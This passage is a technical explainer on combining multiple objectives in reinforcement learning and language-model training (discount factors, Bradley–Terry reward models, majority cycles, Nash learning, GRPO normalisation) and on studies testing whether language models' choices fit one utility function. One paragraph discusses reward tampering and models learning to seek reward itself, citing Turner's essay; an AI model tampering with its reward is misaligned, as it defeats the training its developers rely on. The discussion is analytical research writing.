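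The reward for play now depends on the past, but it becomes Markov again if the state includes the current factor for each objective. This adds one number per objective instead of a record of the whole history. With constant discount factors, these numbers depend only on the day, so an agent that had worked on the first day would also earn only 0.28 for playing on the second. Because the number of days has no limit, an algorithm that learns about each state separately would still have to group or round the values.

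The repair doesn't determine the combined discount factor, γ. Pitis mentions using the highest individual factor or rescaling the weights to add up to 1 at each step, but calls the choice a normative question and leaves it open. The choice matters when comparing futures that follow different histories. It doesn't affect which plan the agent prefers after a given history, because a different γ changes all the later weights in the same proportion.

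### Other ways out

Giving every objective the same discount factor makes an ordinary Markov reward possible. Pitis notes that earlier work on merging MDPs assumed a shared factor without justifying it. This would be a poor solution for the procrastinator. With a factor of 0.9 for both objectives, always playing is worth 5 and always working is worth 3. With a factor of 0.5, they are worth 1 and 0.6. The agent would still play for ever, but its preferences would now rank that above always working. Engineers could prevent this by lowering the reward for play, but they would then be choosing new preferences instead of combining the original ones.

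Another option is to give up dynamic consistency. Replanning without any commitment made the agent play for ever, but complete consistency also has a drawback, because the preferences of the first day then determine what the agent does on every later day. That may suit a procrastinator, but it is harder to defend for a system that serves several generations of people, since later generations may not share the preferences of its first users.

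Pitis considers three ways to take later preferences into account. One is to consider only policies that act the same way whenever the state is the same, and choose the one with the highest average value over all days. The agent then always works, for a value of 3.00, although playing once would raise the first day's value to 3.20 without lowering any later day's value.

Another option is to let the agent commit to a plan for N days and then reset the weights. This captures most of the benefit, since playing once and working for the next 30 days is worth about 3.09 when valued on the first day, whatever happens afterwards. But the agent will play again every N days.

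Pitis prefers historical discounting, which gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. After each step, the new weight is

η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (today's starting weight),

where η is between 0 and 1. At 1 the first day keeps control, and at 0 each day decides for itself. He tries this on a procrastinator whose tastes shift over the first ten days, until it values play only as an occasional break:

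| η | What the agent does | Value from the first day's point of view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At 0.98 the first day loses almost nothing, and the later tastes still dominate eventually. This is only one small example, though. The axioms determine neither η nor the original weights, so someone has to decide how much the past should count against the present.

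Coherence therefore requires less of an agent with many objectives than reinforcement learning usually assumes. If the agent accepts the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, and all its objectives use the same probabilities, its utility must be a weighted sum of their values. That satisfies the first three commitments. The fourth, a discounted sum of Markov rewards, doesn't follow even if each objective satisfies it separately, unless the objectives share a discount factor or the state includes their changing weights. An engineer who sums the rewards at each step and discounts the total by one factor has chosen the objectives' relative weights and given them all the same time preference.

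## Where language-model training combines several rewards

Suppose the courier firm also trains a language model to answer customers' messages, and wants the answers to be accurate, polite and brief. Training combines these aims into one number at several points, and the engineers choose the weights at only one of them.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that scores individual answers. The firm also has a verifier, a program that returns 1 if an answer states the right delivery time and 0 if it doesn't.

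Say a customer asks where a parcel is and the language model writes four answers. The engineers add the reward model's score to twice the verifier's result:

| Answer | Reward model | Verifier | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.22 |

To compute an answer's advantage, the training program subtracts the average of the four totals from the answer's total, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the four totals. This is the rule in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. The program multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, which is the direction to change the parameters to make the answer more likely. It averages the products and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. *A First-Principles Derivation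 of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of update from the usual objective of maximising expected reward.

Answer 2 is pleasant but wrong, and answer 3 is right but curt. Both total rewards equal the average, so this training step does not encourage or discourage either answer.

Several criteria became one number at five places:

1. Each rater weighed accuracy, politeness and brevity to decide which answer was better overall.
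2. The reward model merged the judgements of many raters into one score.
3. The engineers added that score to the verifier's result, using a weight of 2.
4. The advantage compared each total with the other totals in the group.
5. The update combined the effects of all four answers into one change to each parameter.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Engineers usually fit the reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer y a reward r(y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

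P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.

The formula assumes that each answer has a scalar reward and that the difference between two rewards determines what share of raters prefer one answer to the other. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the rewards in each pair are one unit apart, so A must be two units above C, and 88% of raters must prefer A to C. A ranking of the answers alone wouldn't imply that percentage.

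These rewards also aren't the utilities of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which come from choices between gambles. The difference in reward between two answers reflects how consistently raters prefer one, not how strongly. Suppose 99% of raters prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, while 60% prefer an accurate answer to a charming but inaccurate one. The differences in reward are 4.6 and 0.41, so training that maximises expected reward treats correcting the typo as about eleven times as valuable as choosing the accurate answer over the charming one.

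### A majority cycle

Now suppose the raters form three equal groups. Answer A apologises, B explains the delay and C offers a new delivery time.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are circular even though no single rater's are. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. One person who judged answers by three criteria and preferred whichever answer did better on most of them would have the same problem, as the firm did with its three robots.

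No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts that raters will split evenly on each pair. But real data are never perfectly balanced. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that randomness in training would probably leave one answer with a slightly higher reward, and maximising reward would then favour that answer without good reason.

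Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They then assume that each rater ranks the possible answers partly at random, with better answers tending to come first. Under this assumption, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But this probability includes cycles anywhere in the list, even one among three bad answers that the model would never give. Such a cycle would do little harm on a factual question with one good answer.

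The reward model can also go wrong without a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, meaning how often each one beats the others on average. Suppose 60% of raters rank a refund first, a new delivery time second and a voucher last, while 40% rank the new time first, the voucher second and the refund last. The refund beats each alternative with 60% of the raters, so its average is 60%. The new time beats the refund with 40% and the voucher with 100%, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. If the engineers had left out the voucher, the refund would have come first, so the ranking depends on which answers they chose to compare.

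### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model estimates each pair separately instead of giving each answer a score, it can represent a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

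The goal is then a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, meaning that neither could do better by changing while the other stays the same.

In the example, a model that always gives answer A loses to C two-thirds of the time. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent. Against A, for instance, it wins with probability ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½.

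The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the mix of people changes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, the first answer has the highest reward, so a reward-maximising model always gives it. The equilibrium gives the three answers with probabilities of 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. If the first type becomes slightly more common than the others, the reward-maximising model switches entirely to the second answer, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. In practice, engineers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, so it concentrates less on one answer and switches less sharply.

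This does not always protect minorities. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties or that penalty, the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats every other by majority. If 51% of raters put the same answer first, the model always gives that answer and never the ones the other 49% put first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes aligning models with preferences in proportion to how many people hold them.

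Nash learning does not use a scalar reward model, but it still trains on a scalar signal. At each step, the current model and an opponent each produce an answer, and the reward for the current model's answer is the estimated probability that people prefer it to the opponent's. In one of the algorithms, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one, so the reward for a given answer changes during training.

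The objective still gives each policy a real number, its lowest win rate, but that number isn't an expected utility. Always giving A, always giving B and always giving C each score ⅓. The independence axiom therefore requires a mixture of them to score ⅓ too, but it scores ½.

### What normalising the total loses

Engineers who want to use several rewards commonly add them up and apply GRPO to the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reinforce an answer that passes two checks no more than an answer that passes one. Its example has two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the answers have totals of 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same.

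Their alternative normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

| Totals | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalising first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

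Adding rewards together still loses information, even when each is normalised separately first. Liu, Dong and colleagues discuss three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so that every total is 1. They expect their method to produce non-zero advantages, but the second reward is 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel and every advantage is 0. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that answers with equal totals can receive different advantages under separate normalisation, but each answer still ends up with a single number.

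Separate normalisation also changes how much each reward counts relative to the other. In the parcel example, the reward model's scores differ by 2 and the verifier's results by 1, so giving the verifier a weight of 2 made them count equally. After separate normalisation, the verifier counts twice as much, and the four advantages before the final rescaling are 2.60, −0.87, 0.87 and −2.60. Training now encourages the curt but correct answer and discourages the pleasant but wrong one.

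Normalising each reward separately before adding them can be an improvement. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that when engineers add the rewards first, the ones that vary most can dominate regardless of the intended weights. But normalising separately makes the tradeoff between rewards depend on the group of answers. In a large group, passing a check raises the normalised reward by 2 if half the answers pass, and by about 3.3 if one in ten does. The tradeoff between politeness and accuracy can therefore differ unintentionally from one customer's question to the next.

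### How well separate normalisation works

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a small language model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the total | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalisation | 32.8% | 80.7% |

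Dropping the division would also distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained that way in this experiment never learned the format. With a model twice the size, separate normalisation improved accuracy by 1.7 points and format compliance by 0.6 points.

They also trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Across five benchmarks per model, separate normalisation produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and tied in one, so the method controlled length more reliably than it improved accuracy. Other groups have adopted it. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

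Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, and reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often one of the models exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Halving a reward's weight therefore doesn't necessarily halve its effect on the trained model.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this rule, any correct answer scores higher than any incorrect one, but a model can still earn a higher average reward by giving up some correctness for brevity. A model that is always right but always too long averages 1 point, while one that is right 60% of the time and always brief averages 1.2. Liu, Dong and colleagues therefore go too far when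 they describe the rule as forcing the model to maximise the more important reward first.

### Merging gradients

Engineers could compute a separate gradient for each reward instead of summing the rewards, but they would still have to merge the gradients into a single direction. The model has only one set of parameters, and each parameter can move by only one amount per step.

A model with two parameters might have a gradient of (6, 1) for accuracy and (−2, 1) for brevity. A small step changes each reward by approximately the dot product of the step and that reward's gradient. With equal weights, the average gradient is (2, 1). A small step in that direction improves accuracy, because 2 × 6 + 1 × 1 = 13 is positive, but makes answers less brief, because 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3 is negative.

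In a multi-gradient method, the optimiser calculates the weights. One version follows the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are ¼ for accuracy and ¾ for brevity, and the direction is (0, 1), which improves both at a rate of 1. The optimiser recalculates the weights at every step and stops when no small step improves both rewards. Many different tradeoffs between accuracy and brevity can meet that condition. The engineers don't choose which one the firm gets, because it depends on where training started and the path it took.

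A weight-conditioned policy lets the user choose how to weight the rewards. During training, engineers draw new weights for each example, give them to the model with the prompt, and reward the answer by the weighted sum. After training, a customer in a hurry can ask for more weight on brevity. Each update still follows a single direction, but the same parameters can now make many different trade-offs between the rewards. Weighted sums can still miss some compromises.

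### A reward model for each teacher

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep different people's preferences apart for longer by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to each teacher's comparisons, so the learner receives a vector with one reward per teacher. They train six policies, each on a different weighted sum of these rewards, and adjust the weights during training to spread the policies out. The people affected then choose one of the policies.

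The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. In one task, a two-legged runner learns from teachers with different preferences: one favors speed and another favors slow, energy-saving movement. LEMUR came closest to matching a system trained on the teachers' true rewards. Fitting one reward model to all the teachers' comparisons, or averaging the teachers' reward models, produced almost no progress.

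The comparison favours methods with several policies, because it scores each teacher by whichever policy serves that teacher best. It doesn't show that any one policy satisfied both teachers. LEMUR covered clearly more of the possible tradeoffs than a rival method that also had six policies in one of four environments, and was within one standard deviation of it in the other three. Most of the teachers were programs whose preferences followed a weighted sum by design. A small test used human teachers, but they were two of the researchers, who each made 200 comparisons.

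### Letting raters leave a pair unranked

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let raters say that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equal, or the two are incomparable. Most methods discard a comparison if the rater can't decide, but Drago, Mussi and colleagues treat the indecision as evidence that the objectives conflict.

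Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's lead on two objectives. Each label gets a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ\|δ₁ − δ₂\|/√2 + β |

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the rater uses the last two labels. The earlier deliveries scored (5, 1) and (1, 5) for speed and safety, so the leads are 4 and −4. The first two scores are therefore 0, and the last is about 5.7γ + β. Unless γ is small or β is very negative, the rater will probably call the deliveries incomparable. With one objective and neither of the last two labels, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

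The extra label makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, every model of this kind that behaves sensibly for large differences has a non-convex loss. Training can therefore stop at a suboptimal solution, although they give a procedure for finding the best one when there are two objectives.

Even unlimited comparisons don't fully reveal the objectives. Exchanging δ₁ and δ₂ leaves every score in the table unchanged, so with two objectives the engineers can't tell which is speed and which is safety. The strength of the conflict is also uncertain, because a larger γ has the same effect as a larger gap between the objectives. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets fit the same data. The comparisons determine only the sum of the objectives, apart from an arbitrary zero. So the raters no longer need a complete ranking, but the engineers can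 still learn a single number most reliably from them.

### EvoIdeator's priority rule

*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to write research proposals, using what it calls lexicographic rewards. Another language model scores each proposal 0 or 1 on each of nine criteria. The five primary criteria are grounding in existing work, feasibility, the research problem, risks, and method. The four secondary criteria are layout, writing, innovation, and length.

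If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of items it meets out of all nine. The table compares this with a true lexicographic rule, which five points per primary item and one per secondary item would produce for individual proposals:

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | EvoIdeator's reward | True lexicographic score |
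|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 29 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

EvoIdeator's formula isn't lexicographic. The proposal with the highest reward in the table fails two primary items, and meeting one of them would cut its reward from 7 to 4. The formula counts secondary items as much as primary ones below the threshold and ignores them above it, whereas a lexicographic formula would use them only to break ties.

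Like a finite penalty for collisions, the true lexicographic score would stop giving strict priority once the training program averaged it over many proposals. EvoIdeator adds up the rewards for a proposal's successive drafts and subtracts the group's average, so every word of those drafts gets the same advantage.

The trained model did improve in a test on 96 research questions, scored by a different judge from the one used in training. After one round of written feedback, 35% of its proposals dealt adequately with risks, compared with 19% for the untrained model, and 58% had an adequate method, compared with 39%. The share that kept to the length limits was 18%, compared with 33%, which the researchers attribute to the priority given to scientific rigour. But writing and innovation, which are also secondary, improved. The trained model's first drafts met only about 1.5 primary items on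 average and its revised drafts about 3.2. Most of the first drafts, and probably many of the revised ones, therefore fell below the threshold, under which the reward is a plain count of all nine items.

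## Whether language models behave as if they had one utility function

The courier firm's engineers trained their language model with a single reward for each answer, but those rewards don't determine what the trained model prefers. They affect the model only through the answers it gives during training, and very different preferences can produce those same answers.

### What a reward leaves open

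Suppose the reward is 3 for an apology, 2 for an explanation and 1 for a voucher. During training, the model sometimes chooses between an apology and an explanation, and sometimes between an explanation and a voucher, but never between an apology and a voucher. It earns the highest possible reward if it picks the apology in the first case and the explanation in the second.

After training, two models receive a customer's message to which the only possible replies are the apology and the voucher. One model picks the apology, which the reward function scores higher. The other picks the voucher, which makes its choices circular. Both earned the same reward in training, so the difference comes from how they generalised.

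Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens whatever tendencies led to it, and a trained system need not have reward as its goal. For example, if a model never discovers how to tamper with its reward, training never reinforces tampering. One reply is that some algorithms explicitly plan for high predicted reward. Another is that a model that understands its training might seek reward because this works in every training task. A model could come to pursue reward in either way, but a scalar signal doesn't guarantee that it will. The agents trained to vary when they shut down, for instance, learned from a scalar reward to choose as if some options were unranked.

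### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Researchers therefore have to examine the choices of trained models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select mainly pairs that the model seemed to value about equally or that included outcomes with few comparisons.

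They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. The outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so no Thurstonian model can fit a majority cycle.

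Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test, made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted those choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triads were circular, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were an independent coin toss. But many triads were probably easy, since outcomes like a kayak, $500,000 and an asteroid impact have an obvious order.

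The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. This figure is meaningful only if the same utilities explain choices outside the experiment. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

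### How forced choice hides preferential gaps

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, though they acknowledge that decisive choices might still be arranged at random. Forcing a model to answer "A" or "B" can also hide the fact that it can't compare two options, such as a fast delivery and a safe one. If it always picks the option listed first, each option gets 50% when the two orders are combined, and the fitted utilities show a tie. If it falls back on a habit, such as picking the shorter description, it looks decisive.

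Slightly improving one option is more informative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned 100 of the original outcomes into ladders of seven statements, from least to most desirable. They compared each statement with 30 others, 20 times per pair. A ladder passes a comparison if a more desirable statement never wins less often than a less desirable one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons passed by the six models they tested both with and without reasoning before the answer:

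| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Across all 16 configurations, the average was 59.5%. Reasoning helped five of these six models. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the mid-sized one with or without reasoning. The models could tell which statements were better, since they picked the more desirable of two statements from the same ladder 97.3% of the time.

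The test is strict, because a whole comparison fails if there is even one small dip. A curve with no reversals still accounted for about 93% of the variation in win rates. It is also a lenient test, because a flat line passes. Claude Opus 4.6's win rates were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect a weak response to the improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues interpret failures as intransitive preferences, but this assumes the preferences are complete. A model with a gap between a ladder and some other statement could pick the fourth step over that statement, and then the statement over the fifth step, without acting against any preference. Without reasoning, models passed 38% of comparisons about personal freedom and 68% about life and species. Gaps could explain this difference, but Ajayi and colleagues suggest it could also arise because the models' training texts disagree more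 about personal freedom.

### Averages that look coherent

Combining answers can also hide circular choices. Suppose a model chooses among three options under two different wordings:

| Choice | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The majority choices form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A under the first wording, and the reverse cycle under the second. Yet the averages fit the ranking A, B, C.

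In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They used seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 sets (60%), far more than the roughly 0.24% expected if the majorities were random. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets.

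Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, but for three of those four, that ranking matched none of the individual sets. They measured the probabilities of the first word fragment of each answer, with reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

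Mazeika and colleagues also combined answers from both orders of the options, which could have removed some cycles. GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages and several ways of phrasing the question and labelling the options, which supports their conclusion. But the outcomes were so varied that the correlation could be high even if many outcomes of similar utility swapped ranks.

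### One noisy ranking or several rankings

A model's choices could also be circular because it switches between several consistent rankings, much as a group of voters can produce a Condorcet cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young tested this with seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). In one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

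Their statistical test rejected the hypothesis that choices came from a single ranking plus random noise for nearly every model and task, and choices remained circular with the prompt and the order of options held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The researchers suggest this is because models absorb conflicting perspectives from millions of authors and many human raters. But conflicting values can't be the whole explanation, because it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe how OLMo 3 7B compared the populations of American cities, and only one to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas.

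The test also assumes that every option has the same amount of noise, while the Thurstonian model lets the amount differ between options. Suppose three options have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the third is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10. A model would always choose the first over the second, but would choose the first over the third only 58% of the time. This pattern fails Chawla and colleagues' test, even though one noisy utility function explains it. Majority cycles like the one with the athlete are harder to explain this way.

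Wasson and colleagues found much less support for mixtures, since only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. The two results are compatible because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still not fit them fully.

### Choices between gambles

Choices between guaranteed outcomes can't test the independence or continuity axioms, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. The utility fitted to a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes in more capable models.

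Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four vNM axioms. Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often, across several model families and sizes. Some tasks gave the model an explicit goal, so passing those tasks may show that it can follow instructions rather than that it has coherent preferences of its own.

With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a small model, usually chose the gamble with the higher expected value. But it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance. People often have the same preference, and holding it consistently conflicts with Savage's version of expected utility. Prompts that primed the model with even mild fear stopped it gambling altogether. Its choices with and without these prompts might each fit some utility function, but the same function wouldn't fit both.

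In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose among investments with different expected returns and risks. Every model was risk-averse, some more than others, and their choices were almost perfectly transitive. However, changing an option's position could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

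That second effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns menus of options, so it isn't evidence against the vNM independence axiom, which is about mixtures of lotteries. Their completeness test also differs from the vNM completeness axiom. It requires only that the model answer with an option on the menu, so a model that chose at random would pass.

Buchanan and Foster prove that a model's output probabilities for any single prompt fit a random utility model exactly. This is true however the model was trained, so the proof alone doesn't show that the model has stable preferences. For that, the same utilities would also have to explain its choices under other prompts.

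A firm might instead use a language model to estimate what its customers want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If a customer would pay €30 for one item and €20 for another, they should pay €10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates violated such conditions enough that Ford and colleagues conclude no single utility function can faithfully summarise the estimates.

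### Betting against language models

A Dutch book measures the incoherence of probabilities in money. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances of various share price movements, with each question in a separate session. One model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either. At these prices, a bookmaker could buy tickets paying €1 on the fall and the rise for 78.33 cents in total, sell a €1 ticket on "either" for 81.67 cents, and keep 3.34 cents whatever happened. The three tickets' prizes total €3, so the guaranteed profit is 1.1 cents per euro of prizes.

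The largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee against a model measures how incoherent its forecasts are. The average hypothetical profit ranged from 0.2 cents per euro for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but coherence varied far more than accuracy.

In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, the result depended on how the questions were asked. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about the battery level of the user's phone, made the model's forecasts less coherent, and some increased the possible profit about tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. When the researchers asked about all 14 events at once, the profit almost disappeared. The model could therefore give coherent probabilities when related questions were presented together, but it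 didn't do so across separate conversations.

The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than any model used in the ladder or moral tests. None of these studies covers a model released in September 2026 or later.

Training on text can encourage incoherence. Suppose 60% of texts in one language endorse a claim, but only 40% of texts in another do. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 60% or 40%, depending on the language of the question. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) shows that a bookmaker could sell the model a ticket that pays one euro if the claim is true, buy the same ticket back at the lower price, and make a certain profit of 20 cents. It proposes training models to reduce such profits.

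Money pumps have had less attention. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper that describes how to exploit language models' circular preferences with money pumps and their incoherent probabilities with Dutch books. The 2026 studies discussed here measured circular choices, but none ran a series of trades to see how much a model would lose.

### Penalties for incoherent choices

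Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate and train models. The vNM axioms cover infinitely many lotteries, so no finite test can check them fully. Other theorems give exact conditions for a finite set of answers, which engineers can turn into penalties:

| Answers from the model | Penalty | What a penalty of zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of related events | Largest guaranteed Dutch book profit | One probability distribution fits |
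| Purchases at different prices | Share by which budgets must shrink to remove contradictions | One utility function fits, barring exact ties |
| Investments that pay in different circumstances | Similar measure based on the payoffs | One distribution and one risk-averse or risk-neutral utility function fit |

To see how the second works, suppose a model has €10 a day to spend on drinks for the office. On Monday, coffee costs €2 and tea €1, and it buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. On Tuesday, the prices swap, and it buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. Each day, it could have bought the other day's drinks for €8 and had €2 left to buy more. No utility function that always increases with extra drinks fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if the comparison counts only what the model could have bought with less than 80% of its budget, so the penalty is 0.2.

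This penalty can miss a contradiction if one day's purchases cost exactly another day's full budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this with probability 1, provided the model always spends its full budget and chooses each day's purchases without regard to the other days.

The penalty would be zero if the model spent everything on coffee both days, or if it bought only tea. The penalty requires the purchases to fit some utility function but doesn't determine which one, so a model with harmful goals can score perfectly. Andrews, who reports no experiments with the penalties, therefore recommends using them alongside other training signals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

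The penalties also depend on which axioms the engineers choose. The third penalty can count against a model for preferring known risks to unknown ones, even if the firm wants that kind of caution. Andrews points to weaker sets of axioms that allow this preference. Economists have already turned some of these sets into tests for finite sets of choices.
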